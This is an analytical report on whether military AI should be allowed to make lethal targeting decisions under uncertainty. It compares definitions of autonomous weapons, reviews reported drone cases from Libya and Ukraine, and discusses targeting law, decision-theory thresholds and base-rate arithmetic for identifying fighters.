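# Military AI empowered to make lethal decisions under high uncertainty: should it be built?

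## When is a machine making a lethal decision, and what makes it uncertain?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that once needed human perception or judgement, from sorting satellite photographs and planning supply routes to flying drones. Most of it has no role in using weapons. Some of it proposes targets to officers, some steers missiles, and some runs autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and strike targets without further human intervention. Autonomous weapons are older than modern AI. Navies have mounted guns that shoot down incoming missiles by themselves since around 1980. The newer element is machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. With it, a small drone can search for vehicles or people in areas where civilians also live.

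Governments, lawyers and philosophers have argued for more than a decade about whether anyone should build weapons that make lethal decisions. The hardest cases involve AI with authority to kill when it is unclear who the target is, who is nearby or how the system will behave. A machine's authority to kill is separate from the uncertainty it faces. For example, a ship's gun may fire without human approval at an unmistakable missile. Human decisions can also be highly uncertain, as when a soldier at a checkpoint, with no machine involved, must decide whether to shoot while knowing almost nothing about the approaching car.

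### The steps of a strike

Soldiers often call the sequence from spotting a target to destroying it the kill chain. Armed forces divide it differently, but six steps are enough for this debate. Someone or something has to find an object, identify it, choose it as the one to strike, approve the strike, hit it and assess the result. The lethal decision combines two of these steps, choosing a particular person or object to strike and approving the strike.

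| Step | Decision-support system | Last-mile guidance | Ship's missile-defence gun | Drone sent to hunt an area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | machine | human, watching the drone's video | machine, by radar | machine, by camera or other sensor |
| Identify | machine suggests, human checks | human | machine | machine |
| Choose | machine proposes, human accepts or rejects | human | machine | machine |
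| Approve | human | human | nobody approves the particular missile; the crew can stop the gun | nobody approves the particular target |
| Hit | whatever weapon the human orders | machine steers | machine | machine |
| Assess | human, often with software | human | machine, with the crew watching | human, if anyone can see the result |

A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions, which a human then accepts or rejects. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems back to the 1970s, when they ran on hand-built decision trees. One of its current examples is MetaConstellation, made by the American company Palantir. It merges feeds from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media, and staff can question it in plain English. Other systems go further and nominate targets. The human still makes the lethal decision, at least formally,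 but an officer who approves every proposal without scrutiny makes it in name only.

Last-mile guidance automates only the final step of an attack, after a person has chosen the target. A pilot picks out a truck on a video feed, the radio link drops as the drone closes in, and software steers the drone into that truck.

The crew of an American warship can set the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, to fire automatically at whatever fits its settings. A hunting drone works the same way over a larger area. Its operator sets the area, a length of time and a target profile, which is the pattern of sensor data that the weapon treats as a target. The drone then searches for and attacks whatever matches the profile. In both cases people choose the settings in advance, and the machine makes the lethal decision. In this report, an AI is empowered when it makes that decision and the decision takes effect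 without a human approving the particular target.

Many writers instead sort weapons by the human's place in a "loop". *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, distinguishes weapons with a human in the loop, which do nothing without human action, from weapons with a human on the loop, who can step in, and weapons with the human out of the loop. Its own example shows that these categories can be hard to apply. A commander switches on a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within an area, and can also switch it off. *Warfare* argues that the off switch doesn't put the commander on the loop, because the gun both selects and engages targets, and because humans are so much worse than the machine at monitoring and reacting. But it concedes that the difference between "on" and "out of" the loop is one of degree. Asking who approves the particular target gives a clearer answer.

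A commander who launches a hunting drone decides that something in the area may die, and the software then chooses the target. "Lethal decision" here means the software's choice, and the phrase implies nothing about whether the machine understands or intends anything. The International Committee of the Red Cross objects to speaking of machine decisions at all. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) states that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, and that machines perform only technical tasks. This wording is meant to keep responsibility on people, which is sensible, but it treats the commander's choice and the software's as one.

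### Two definitions and a landmine

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which binds American forces, defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". "Engage" is the military word for strike. A weapon that an operator can override still counts as autonomous, and the department calls it operator-supervised.

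The department contrasts autonomous weapons with semi-autonomous ones, which are meant to strike only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Software may find and rank possible targets, time the shot and guide the weapon in, as long as the operator chooses what to strike. Last-mile guidance therefore counts as semi-autonomous. So does a homing missile that locks on after launch, provided its crew uses it in a way that makes it likely that only the selected targets will be in the seeker's view. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not, so a drone sent to look for any tank of one model is autonomous under this definition.

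The ICRC has moved close to the American wording. ICRC (2026) also describes weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It adds that signals from the environment trigger the strike by matching a generalised target profile, so the user cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where. Peter Maurer, then the ICRC's president, said in a speech that such weapons "fire themselves when triggered by their environment, not by the user" (Defense One, 2021).

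By this test, the ICRC counts several existing systems as autonomous weapons, including ships' close-in guns, mines, active protection systems that shoot down projectiles aimed at a vehicle, and some loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target to dive into). It excludes decision-support systems and weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target someone has already defined. It also notes that an autonomous weapon need not contain AI.

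Definitions of autonomous weapons that leave out the software have drawn criticism. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposes treating the AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system itself. This is the software that merges sensor feeds and selects targets. The proposal matters most when targeting software sends orders directly to a separate drone. Neither looks autonomous when examined alone, because the drone hits only the target it was assigned and the software carries no warhead, yet no human approved the target.

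Landmines are hard to classify. The researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde told the news agency AFP, in Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026), that an anti-personnel mine is autonomous in one sense, since the victim's footstep sets it off. The ICRC agrees. The Department of Defense exempts mines from its directive, though nothing in its definition obviously excludes them. Whether a mine qualifies depends largely on the meaning of "select". Heather Roff, a researcher on autonomous weapons, asked in an interview with the Future of Life Institute whether it means select or merely detect. A pressure plate detects, so the mine qualifies if detection is enough. If selecting requires sorting one candidate from another, the mine doesn't qualify, and someone then has to say how much sorting a sensor must do before it selects.

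The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, a statement to diplomats, explains that the organisation wants mines included because they share an underlying problem with the newest drones: the weapon triggers the strike, and the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target. States accepted limits on mines because so many civilians died as a result. The comparison is strong, but AI could make a drone either less or more dangerous than a mine. A drone with a camera and a good classifier might be able to tell a child from a soldier, which a mine cannot do, but it also searches for targets instead of staying where it was put. The mine is best classed as an autonomous weapon without empowered AI. It shows that the user's ignorance of the target is an old problem, but not whether AI makes that problem better or worse.

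Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons". Tan imagines a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. It is unclear whether the drones may attack them individually, because the commander chose a specific group of targets that no longer exists as a group. *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*, from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, adds that many existing weapons, such as the guns that protect bases from rockets and mortar shells, fit several of the American definitions depending on the mode in which they run.

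A White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, but the department had apparently not published a replacement by early December. Even so, the terms have a common core, since the American and Red Cross definitions now agree on the ship's gun, the hunting drone and last-mile guidance. They disagree about mines, and both are vague about how loosely a human may describe a target and still count as having chosen it.

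### Three sources of doubt

High uncertainty means serious doubt about the target's identity, about who else would be harmed, or about how the system will act.

Identifying a lawful target takes more than recognising a shape. Some objects, such as missiles, are military by nature, but most become lawful targets only because of how someone is using them. People are even harder to classify. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The law still protects a thief who wants to sell them, but one who means to help the enemy is a lawful target during the theft. A camera would record the same act in both cases. Sensor data may also show little difference between a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and one about to raise it and fire.

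Even when the system identifies the target correctly, uncertainty about the surroundings remains. The man in the car may be the commander the operator intended to target, but the car may be passing people waiting for a bus.

The last source of uncertainty is the system's own behaviour. The target profile has to match only lawful targets, the sensor has to read the scene correctly, the software has to respond as designed, and the munition has to land where it should. Small failure rates add up across these steps. If each of the four worked 95 per cent of the time (an invented figure), independently of the others, all four would work together about 81 per cent of the time. Enemies will also try to make the system fail. The U.S. Department of Defense lists jamming, spoofing, decoys and enemy cyber-attacks among the causes of failure, alongside coding errors and human error. The ICRC worries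 most about software that keeps learning after launch and about swarms whose joint behaviour nobody designed. Software that is frozen after testing avoids the first problem, but it can still encounter a scene unlike anything in its tests.

Uncertainty also depends on who assesses it and when. ICRC (2019) traces the unpredictable effects of autonomous weapons to the user's uncertainty about the specific target and about the timing and location of the strike. The user has this uncertainty at launch, but a drone's camera may resolve some of it an hour later. A defender of these weapons will say that the relevant uncertainty is the system's when it strikes. The ICRC replies that the law requires human assessment and that no human takes part after launch, so commanders must judge, at activation, every strike that might follow, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. It acknowledges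 that experts disagree about when an attack legally begins. Whether assessed at launch or at the strike, uncertainty is much lower for a five-minute search of empty desert than for a six-hour search over a town.

A missile-defence gun at sea scores low on all three counts. It targets small, very fast objects coming straight at the ship, and few civilian objects match that profile. Open water surrounds the target. The gun follows narrow rules, and a crew stands by to stop it. The remaining danger is mostly to friendly aircraft and other ships within range. A drone targeting armed men in a village scores much higher. Some of the men with rifles are fighters and others are guarding livestock, and one of the fighters may be wounded and trying to surrender. Families are behind the walls. The classifier's training data may not have included this light, this clothing or these tools. Both weapons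 are autonomous by either definition, so a verdict on "autonomous weapons" in general would apply equally to both.

### What the law asks

Three rules of international humanitarian law, also called the law of war, apply to every strike. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objects. It also protects anyone who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Under the rule of precautions, attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means and timing that spare civilians, and call off the strike if it turns out to be unlawful.

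Each rule requires knowledge that an attacker lacks under high uncertainty. An attacker cannot apply distinction without identifying the target, or weigh proportionality without some idea of who is nearby. Precautions assume that the attacker can foresee what the weapon will do and that someone can still stop it. How much doubt the law allows is a separate question.

### Three objections, and two acts to object to

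People who oppose empowered AI often give three reasons together. The first is that the machine will kill the wrong people too often. This is an empirical claim that gets stronger as uncertainty rises, and it would fail if the system erred less than the soldiers it replaced. The second is that nobody can fairly be blamed when the machine kills wrongly. A single wrongful death raises this problem, so a low error rate does not remove it, but a change in law or command practice might. The third is that letting a machine decide to kill someone is wrong in itself, even if the machine never errs and a general accepts the blame for everything it does. No engineering could answer this objection, but it has little force against a gun that shoots down missiles, because nobody need die when the gun works.

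Someone who objects only to a weapon's errors should welcome it once it passes good enough tests, but someone who objects to delegating the decision should oppose it just as firmly however well it performs. The objections also apply unevenly to the four systems. Wood and colleagues argue that a critique of one kind of military AI will not always apply to another. For example, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, is a serious objection to decision-support systems. A hunting drone doesn't propose targets for its user to approve, so the objection there has to be about something else, such as users trusting the drone too much when choosing where to send it.

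Building a weapon is also a different act from using it. The U.S. Department of Defense requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before operational use. Supervised systems that defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases are exempt if they target equipment rather than people. Each approval covers particular missions, targets and surroundings, and a substantial change to any of them requires a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the whole procedure in cases of urgent military need.

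Humanitarian law makes a related distinction between weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and lawful weapons that are used indiscriminately, which is a crime. It bans the first kind outright, because nobody can direct them at a specific military target in the conditions for which they were designed. The ICRC includes in this kind any autonomous weapon whose output its user cannot understand, predict or explain, and likens using one to blind firing. A state might want other autonomous weapons for testing, for use at sea or for learning how to defeat an enemy's version, so an argument against sending a drone over the village is not enough to show that the drone should not be built. An opponent of building it also has to make a claim about what armed forces do with a weapon once they own it, and the waiver for urgent need is some evidence for that claim.

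## What have weapons that choose their own targets done so far?

Autonomous weapons have attacked machines for decades. Besides ships' guns, the classic example is the Harpy, an Israeli drone from the 1980s. It can circle for up to nine hours until it detects the signal of an air-defence radar, which no passer-by emits, and then dives into the radar. Empowered AI that picks out vehicles, fuel tanks or people by camera has a much shorter record, consisting of a disputed report from Libya and a few cases from the war in Ukraine. Much of what is known about these cases comes from manufacturers or officials of a country at war, who have a stake in how they are reported.

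### Libya, 2020

In March 2020 troops of Libya's UN-backed government broke out of Tripoli and drove back the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. Turkey supported them with drones, including the Kargu-2, a quadcopter that the Turkish company STM built to dive at a target and explode. A year later a UN panel of experts reported that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. The panel added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case in the ICRC's online casebook, reprints the passage and some reactions to it.

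Several news outlets suggested that this might be the first time killer robots had hunted people on their own. The panel did not say this. It attributed the attacks to piloted drones "or" autonomous weapons, without specifying which carried out any given attack, and its remark about data links describes only what the weapons could do without one. One news article took the panel's phrase "significant casualties" to mean Haftar's troops, but in the original it seems to refer to their air-defence systems. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, noted that long-range missiles and howitzers were also firing in the same battle. Theatrum Belli, a French military site, adds that the panel worked mostly from testimony and social media because war and the pandemic made travel difficult. It is hard to see how anyone could have established that the drones flew without human control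 without equipment to intercept their radio traffic.

The Turkish denials are not entirely consistent. STM, which makes the Kargu-2, denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021). In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, İsmail Demir, then Turkey's head of defence procurement, conceded that Turkey had the technology to field such a capability but insisted that humans stayed in control. STM's product description mentions onboard machine learning for use against vehicles and people. The Kargu-2 could probably choose its own targets in 2020, but nobody has shown that one did.

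In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the lawyer Hitoshi Nasu argues that whether the drone could recognize wounded or surrendering men matters more than whether it made the "first" killing. Haftar's men were retreating, and there may have been such men among them. Nasu doubts that image recognition could identify a man who is unconscious or has internal injuries.

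### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

In June 2026 a Ukrainian drone manufacturer openly described an autonomous attack on people. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a co-owner of Aero Center, told New Scientist that ten quadcopters had attacked Russian positions two years earlier, near the towns of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* reports that the drones were programmed to fly 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes and then switch to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets by itself.

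People chose only the area and the moment of launch, leaving the rest to the software. The target profile was apparently very broad, since Kokhanovskyy said that "Everything it sees will be killed". The drones sent back no video, so nobody watched the attack. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), piloted drones later inspected the area and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

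That is weak evidence. Artillery or another drone could also have killed soldiers on such a contested front, and the tally doesn't show what most of the ten quadcopters hit, if anything. A later flight also couldn't establish whether one of the men had been trying to surrender. Kokhanovskyy also has a motive to promote the test. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that he wants Ukraine to change its rules against fully autonomous targeting and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says Kyiv is unlikely to.

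Still, the test probably took place, since it would be odd for a manufacturer to invent a kind of attack that his own government officially forbids. Its results are much less certain, and neither of the two explanations for the project's lack of progress since then comes with data. Kokhanovskyy blames legal restrictions. One academic who spoke to New Scientist concluded instead that the trial must have shown drones to be more effective with a human in the loop.

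### The V2U

Russia has used its V2U drone many times. Its first known combat use was in February 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). The drone takes off from a catapult, carries a warhead of about three kilograms and has a range of at least 40 kilometres. It seems to navigate by comparing its camera's view with stored pictures of the terrain, and Ukraine's military intelligence service says that it can also search for and select targets. Kateryna Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026) adds that the drone reportedly runs a trained version of YOLOv5, a freely available program for detecting objects in images.

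In May 2025 seven V2U drones struck the village of Velykyi Burluk in north-eastern Ukraine. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who has examined recovered V2Us, said the drones had apparently detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market. They formed a circle, perhaps identifying each other by the colours on their wings, and then dived. CSIS says with more certainty that the group left its planned mission and chose its targets autonomously.

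But by CSIS's own account, the V2Us that Ukrainians intercepted in June and July 2025 still contained LTE modems, which connect to mobile phone networks. Long War Journal notes that a pilot could fly the drone over that link, so a person may have chosen the market. If the software chose it, Long War Journal suggests that the AI may have been unable to tell civilian from military targets, or that the Russians may have set it to attack civilian vehicles because Ukrainian soldiers often drive them. In the second case, the drones would have worked as designed, and the fault would lie with whoever set their targets.

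V2U drones from October and November 2025 had no modem or other external link, and CSIS reasonably concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. The missing modem proves that nobody was flying the drones, but not that they chose their own targets, since a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need a modem either. The V2U's object-detection software is better evidence that it chooses its targets.

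### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, about six small drones flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. One crashed into a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) traced the deaths to an experimental AI system. It relies on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage.

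The drones were Molniyas, cheap Russian aircraft made largely of foam and plywood. According to Meduza's summary, *NYT* (2026), they had cameras but no antennas, and none of the group was transmitting radio signals. They carried Jetson Orin modules, small computers that the American chip company Nvidia sells to students and start-ups for a few hundred dollars. Nvidia doesn't sell them in Russia, but they are easy to get from resellers. Ukrainian officials said that the module from the attack wasn't encrypted, so they could see the terrain pictures that kept the drone on course and read code showing which kinds of objects its makers had trained it to recognise and attack, such as propane tanks.

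This is the best-documented case so far, but the evidence has gaps. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules in two other drones, which had failed to explode, were Jetson Orins. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. The account of the code comes from Ukrainian officials.

Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to this particular petrol station. The software was to choose only the exact object to hit, most likely a propane tank, near the end of the flight. So Kramer's headline is wrong that AI guided the attack "entirely". Anyone who sends explosives to a petrol station in a city must expect people to be nearby, and if the drone had worked perfectly and blown up a propane tank, it might have killed more of them.

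According to The Insider, an investigative news site, the drone failed to get round a building near the station on the way to its target. Nobody has reported that it mistook the student for a soldier, or that it was aiming at a person at all, so the case is poor evidence that AI confuses civilians with combatants. A piloted drone can also hit a building, but nobody could steer this one away or call it off after launch. Whoever is to blame for the deaths, the case is therefore better evidence of uncertainty about how a system will behave.

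Bondar told the Times that these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with self-targeting AI. The CSIS study had linked the V2U to civilian casualties three months earlier, but the two statements may be compatible because "casualties" can include the wounded. Local air-defence officials say that Russia has aimed its test drones at petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. The officials don't know why Russia chose these targets.

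Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, told the Times that Ukrainian forces were testing AI that selects its own targets in Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014. There have been no reports of deaths. The trials may break Ukraine's own rules, but sources describe those rules differently. Small Wars Journal describes a general ban on fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, whereas Tom's Hardware and dev.ua describe a ban that covers human targets. Under the narrower ban, Ukraine could let software choose a radar or a fuel depot as a target.

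### Jamming and the hunt for pilots

Both armies are moving towards autonomy largely because radio links fail. A pilot steers an ordinary attack drone by watching its video feed, and the enemy can jam the connection by broadcasting powerful noise on the same frequencies. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within a radius of 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot loses control of an incoming drone during its final approach. Hills and buildings also block the signal, and Ukrainian jammers sometimes disable Ukrainian drones.

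Last-mile guidance lets drones attack despite local jammers. One Ukrainian system uses one algorithm to track the target the pilot has marked and another to fly the drone. In combat, target recognition now works from about one kilometre away on average, up from 300 metres, so a drone can lock on well outside a jammer's radius and no longer needs its pilot when it flies in.

Autonomous navigation greatly improves hit rates. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap attack drones succeed only 10 to 15 per cent of the time, and that highly skilled pilots usually reach only 30 to 50 per cent. CSIS puts the success rate with autonomous navigation at around 70 to 80 per cent, and found that one or two drones could often do the work of eight or nine. That is consistent with the success rates, since a hit takes about eight drones on average at 12 per cent and 1.3 at 75 per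 cent.

But these estimates come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, not controlled trials. The improvement is also smaller for the best pilots, between 1.4 and 2.7 times. A strike counted as successful may have hit a tank but missed its weak spot. Most importantly, success here means reaching a target that a person had already chosen, so the figures don't show how well software chooses targets.

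Only about 0.5 per cent of the drones Ukraine bought in 2024 had AI guidance. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have it. Every mass-produced Russian Molniya drone has a basic version of this guidance, and Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025 alone. The basic version follows whatever the operator has marked, without identifying it. The Zaporizhzhia drones belonged to the same family but had a computer that could recognise kinds of objects. The extra hardware needed to turn a drone with last-mile guidance into an autonomous weapon can therefore cost as little as a few hundred dollars.

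Last-mile guidance still needs a working link until the pilot has seen the target, which may never happen where jamming covers a wide area. One solution is to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable, but the cable adds weight and limits the drone's endurance. Another is to let the software find the target, as in a V2U without a modem, which has no control link to jam.

Kramer writes that drone pilots have also become prime targets, and CSIS describes an elite Russian formation, Rubicon, that hunts the antennas and satellite terminals used in Ukraine's drone operations. An autonomous drone needs no pilot within the enemy's reach. This is especially important to Ukraine, which has fewer soldiers than Russia and whose military told CSIS that its central aim is to take people out of direct combat. Heavy jamming is an army's strongest reason to let software choose targets, but it also prevents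 people from checking those choices.

### No count of strikes, no error rate

The error rate of these weapons can't be calculated because both the number of wrong strikes and the total number of strikes are unknown. The closest figure to a total is Beskrestnov's May 2025 estimate that Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 V2U drones a day, or 900 to 1,500 a month. This is a single observer's count of drones used, and it may include drones that were under a pilot's control or hit nothing.

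The known cases are also a skewed sample. Investigators could examine the Zaporizhzhia system because the drones came down in a city that Ukraine controls, some of them without exploding. A drone that hits a Russian or Ukrainian trench as intended destroys itself, and its owner may be the only one who knows that no human chose the target. Small Wars Journal notes that weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. A witness might not be able to tell either, because a Kargu-2 looks the same whether a person or a program is flying it.

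The Ukrainian test wasn't made public for two years. During that time CSIS, after dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, concluded that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield". Its demanding definition of autonomy may explain part of the discrepancy, but the example still shows that a lack of reports is weak evidence that such weapons haven't been used. Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia and a short list of known disasters are too little evidence to conclude either that such drones are safe or that they kill civilians more often than piloted drones or artillery do. To calculate an error rate, an army would need a record of each target the software chose and of what was really there, but a drone that has no radio link and explodes on impact doesn't send back that information.

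## How sure must an attacker be before killing?

Even if an army knew how often its drones struck the wrong people, it would still have to decide what error rate to accept. International humanitarian law has a rule for doubtful targets, but it sets no numerical limit on how much doubt is allowed.

### The rule on doubt

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, binds 174 states but not the United States. Under Article 50(1), an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Under Article 52(3), an attacker who doubts whether the enemy is using a normally civilian place, such as a home, school or place of worship, for military action must presume that it is not. Article 57 requires precautions, including doing "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. According to Lawfare, this duty to verify also binds the United States as customary law.

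The usual test under Article 50(1) is reasonableness. In its *Galić* judgment of 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that nobody may attack a person when it is "not reasonable to believe", given the attacker's circumstances and information, that the person is a combatant. Taken literally, the article would forbid nearly every attack, because some doubt almost always remains. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, calls that reading unrealistic in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War, 2023) and argues that the treaty's negotiators never intended it.

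The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* stated in 2015 that "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects". Officials worried that a presumption would endanger civilians, as Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts recall in *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer*, probably because it would reward fighters for hiding among them. The Pentagon revised the manual in July 2023, and commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military targets. But the manual still lets them attack despite "some doubt" if they act in good faith, take feasible precautions to verify the target and try to reduce the risk to civilians.

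Armed forces have described the certainty they want in phrases rather than percentages: "reasonable certainty" on a card of American rules for Iraq, "near certainty" for American counter-terrorism strikes, and "substantial doubt" in the British manual. Schmitt thinks a single threshold would be a mistake. How much certainty is reasonable depends on the time available, the risk to civilians if the attacker is wrong, the risk to friendly forces and the military advantage at stake. A soldier with two seconds to judge a man running at a checkpoint can't make the checks that a planner with a week can make on a building. Schmitt also thinks the law tolerates more doubt when the target is more valuable.

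A military lawyer complains in *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status* that advisers must now tell commanders to presume that a target is a civilian but can't say how much certainty overcomes the presumption. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, also finds that the revision creates confusion about how to implement it. Outsiders have the added difficulty that the test depends on what the attacker knew, which the physical damage doesn't show. Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that this body of law is badly suited to giving the public quick answers after an attack kills civilians.

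The presumption also depends on somebody having a doubt. On 28 February 2026 an American airstrike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab, Iran. A UN fact-finding mission examined this strike and one other and concluded that the United States had committed war crimes. Lawyers have criticised its reasoning in *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) and, more mildly, in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026). According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*, an internal report attributed the misidentification of the school to human error and found the technology involved was not at fault.

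Article 52(3) protects places like schools. But if the people who approved the strike felt no doubt, the presumption gave them no reason to stop, and only proper verification could have saved the school. Völkerrechtsblog argues that when AI helps to select targets, the duty to verify must include precautions to ensure the system is accurate and reliable. These precautions matter even more for an empowered AI, because a rule about doubt has no effect when the system is confident but wrong.

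### A threshold from benefits and harms

Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers a way to derive a number. Let p be the probability that the target is lawful, B the good that a correct strike does, and C the harm that a wrong strike does. Count holding fire as zero. The expected value of striking is then pB − (1 − p)C, which is positive only if

p > C / (B + C)

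If killing a civilian is nine times as bad as killing a fighter is good, an attacker must be at least 90 per cent sure that the target is a fighter. The threshold is 50 per cent if the harm and the good are equal, and 99 per cent if the harm is 99 times the good.

The formula reproduces Schmitt's sliding scale. If the target's value triples and the harm of a mistake stays the same, the threshold falls from 90 to 75 per cent. Schmitt adds that attackers should discount a target's value by the chance that destroying it won't have the desired effect. If that chance is one half, B halves and the threshold rises from 90 to about 95 per cent.

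Even when a target passes the threshold, it may be better to keep watching before striking. Suppose p is 92 per cent, B is 1 and C is 9. Striking now has an expected value of 0.2. If ten more minutes of watching would establish who the target is, but half of the lawful targets would escape in that time, waiting is worth 0.92 × 0.5, or 0.46, more than twice as much. This is a practical argument for Article 57's duty to verify, and it applies to any drone with enough battery left to circle.

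The formula covers only doubt about the target. It leaves out bystanders, whom the attacker has to consider separately under the rule of proportionality.

### Twenty fighters among a thousand people

The probability p depends on both the detector and the base rate, the share of people in the area who are lawful targets. Members of armed groups often live among civilians and may wear no uniform, as the Reiss Center on Law and Security points out, so in many places the base rate is low.

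In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 20 are fighters, and a drone's detector correctly flags 95 per cent of fighters and wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilians. These figures are invented, but a manufacturer would be glad to advertise a detector this accurate. It flags 19 of the 20 fighters, but it also flags about 20 of the 980 civilians, because civilians far outnumber fighters. A flagged person is therefore a fighter only 49 per cent of the time.

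| Fighters among 1,000 people | Civilians wrongly flagged | Flagged fighters | Flagged civilians | Chance that a flagged person is a fighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 19 | 20 | 49% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 19 | 2 | 91% |
| 160 | 2% | 152 | 17 | 90% |
| 900 | 2% | 855 | 2 | 99.8% |

To reach 90 per cent in the town, the engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.2 per cent, roughly a tenth of what it was. Finding more of the fighters would hardly help, because even if the detector caught all 20, only about half the people it flagged would be fighters. Along a trench line where 900 of the 1,000 people are fighters, 99.8 per cent of those the original detector flags are fighters. It passes the 90 per cent threshold once about 16 per cent of the people present are fighters.

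So a commander can't tell from a test result such as "95 per cent accurate" whether a drone is safe to send to a particular place. The trench line can also come to resemble the town within days, if the soldiers withdraw and the residents come home.

A second check can help a great deal. If another detector with the same error rates examined everyone the first had flagged, and made its mistakes independently, 98 per cent of the people flagged twice would be fighters. But independence is hard to achieve. Schmitt's example of a doubtful target is a person with digging tools beside a road, who may be about to bury a bomb or may be a farmer on the way to work. A second camera would show the same tools, so it could lead to the same mistake.

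### Killing and letting die

The formula lets a large enough benefit outweigh a civilian's death. Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, attacks this reasoning, which he calls the "Balancing Approach". Suppose a man on a road will kill nine soldiers if he is a bomber. If every life counts equally, B is nine times C, and the threshold falls to 10 per cent. The formula would then permit a soldier to shoot a man who was 85 per cent likely to be a farmer. Haque thinks such implications are enough to reject the approach. In his view, it ignores that killing someone is morally worse than failing to save someone, and that killing a civilian intentionally is morally worse than doing so unintentionally.

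Haque argues that a soldier may not intentionally kill anyone without reasonably believing that the person is a combatant, however great the military advantage. Above that minimum, the certainty required depends on the harm a mistake would cause and on the difference between killing and letting die. A planned killing of someone who poses no immediate threat requires, except in rare cases, conclusive reason to believe that the person is a combatant. Soldiers must take whatever risks are needed to become that certain, or hold their fire. An army using drones has less excuse for shooting early because it can fly a drone closer for a better look without endangering a pilot, although losing the drone may still expose the troops it was protecting.

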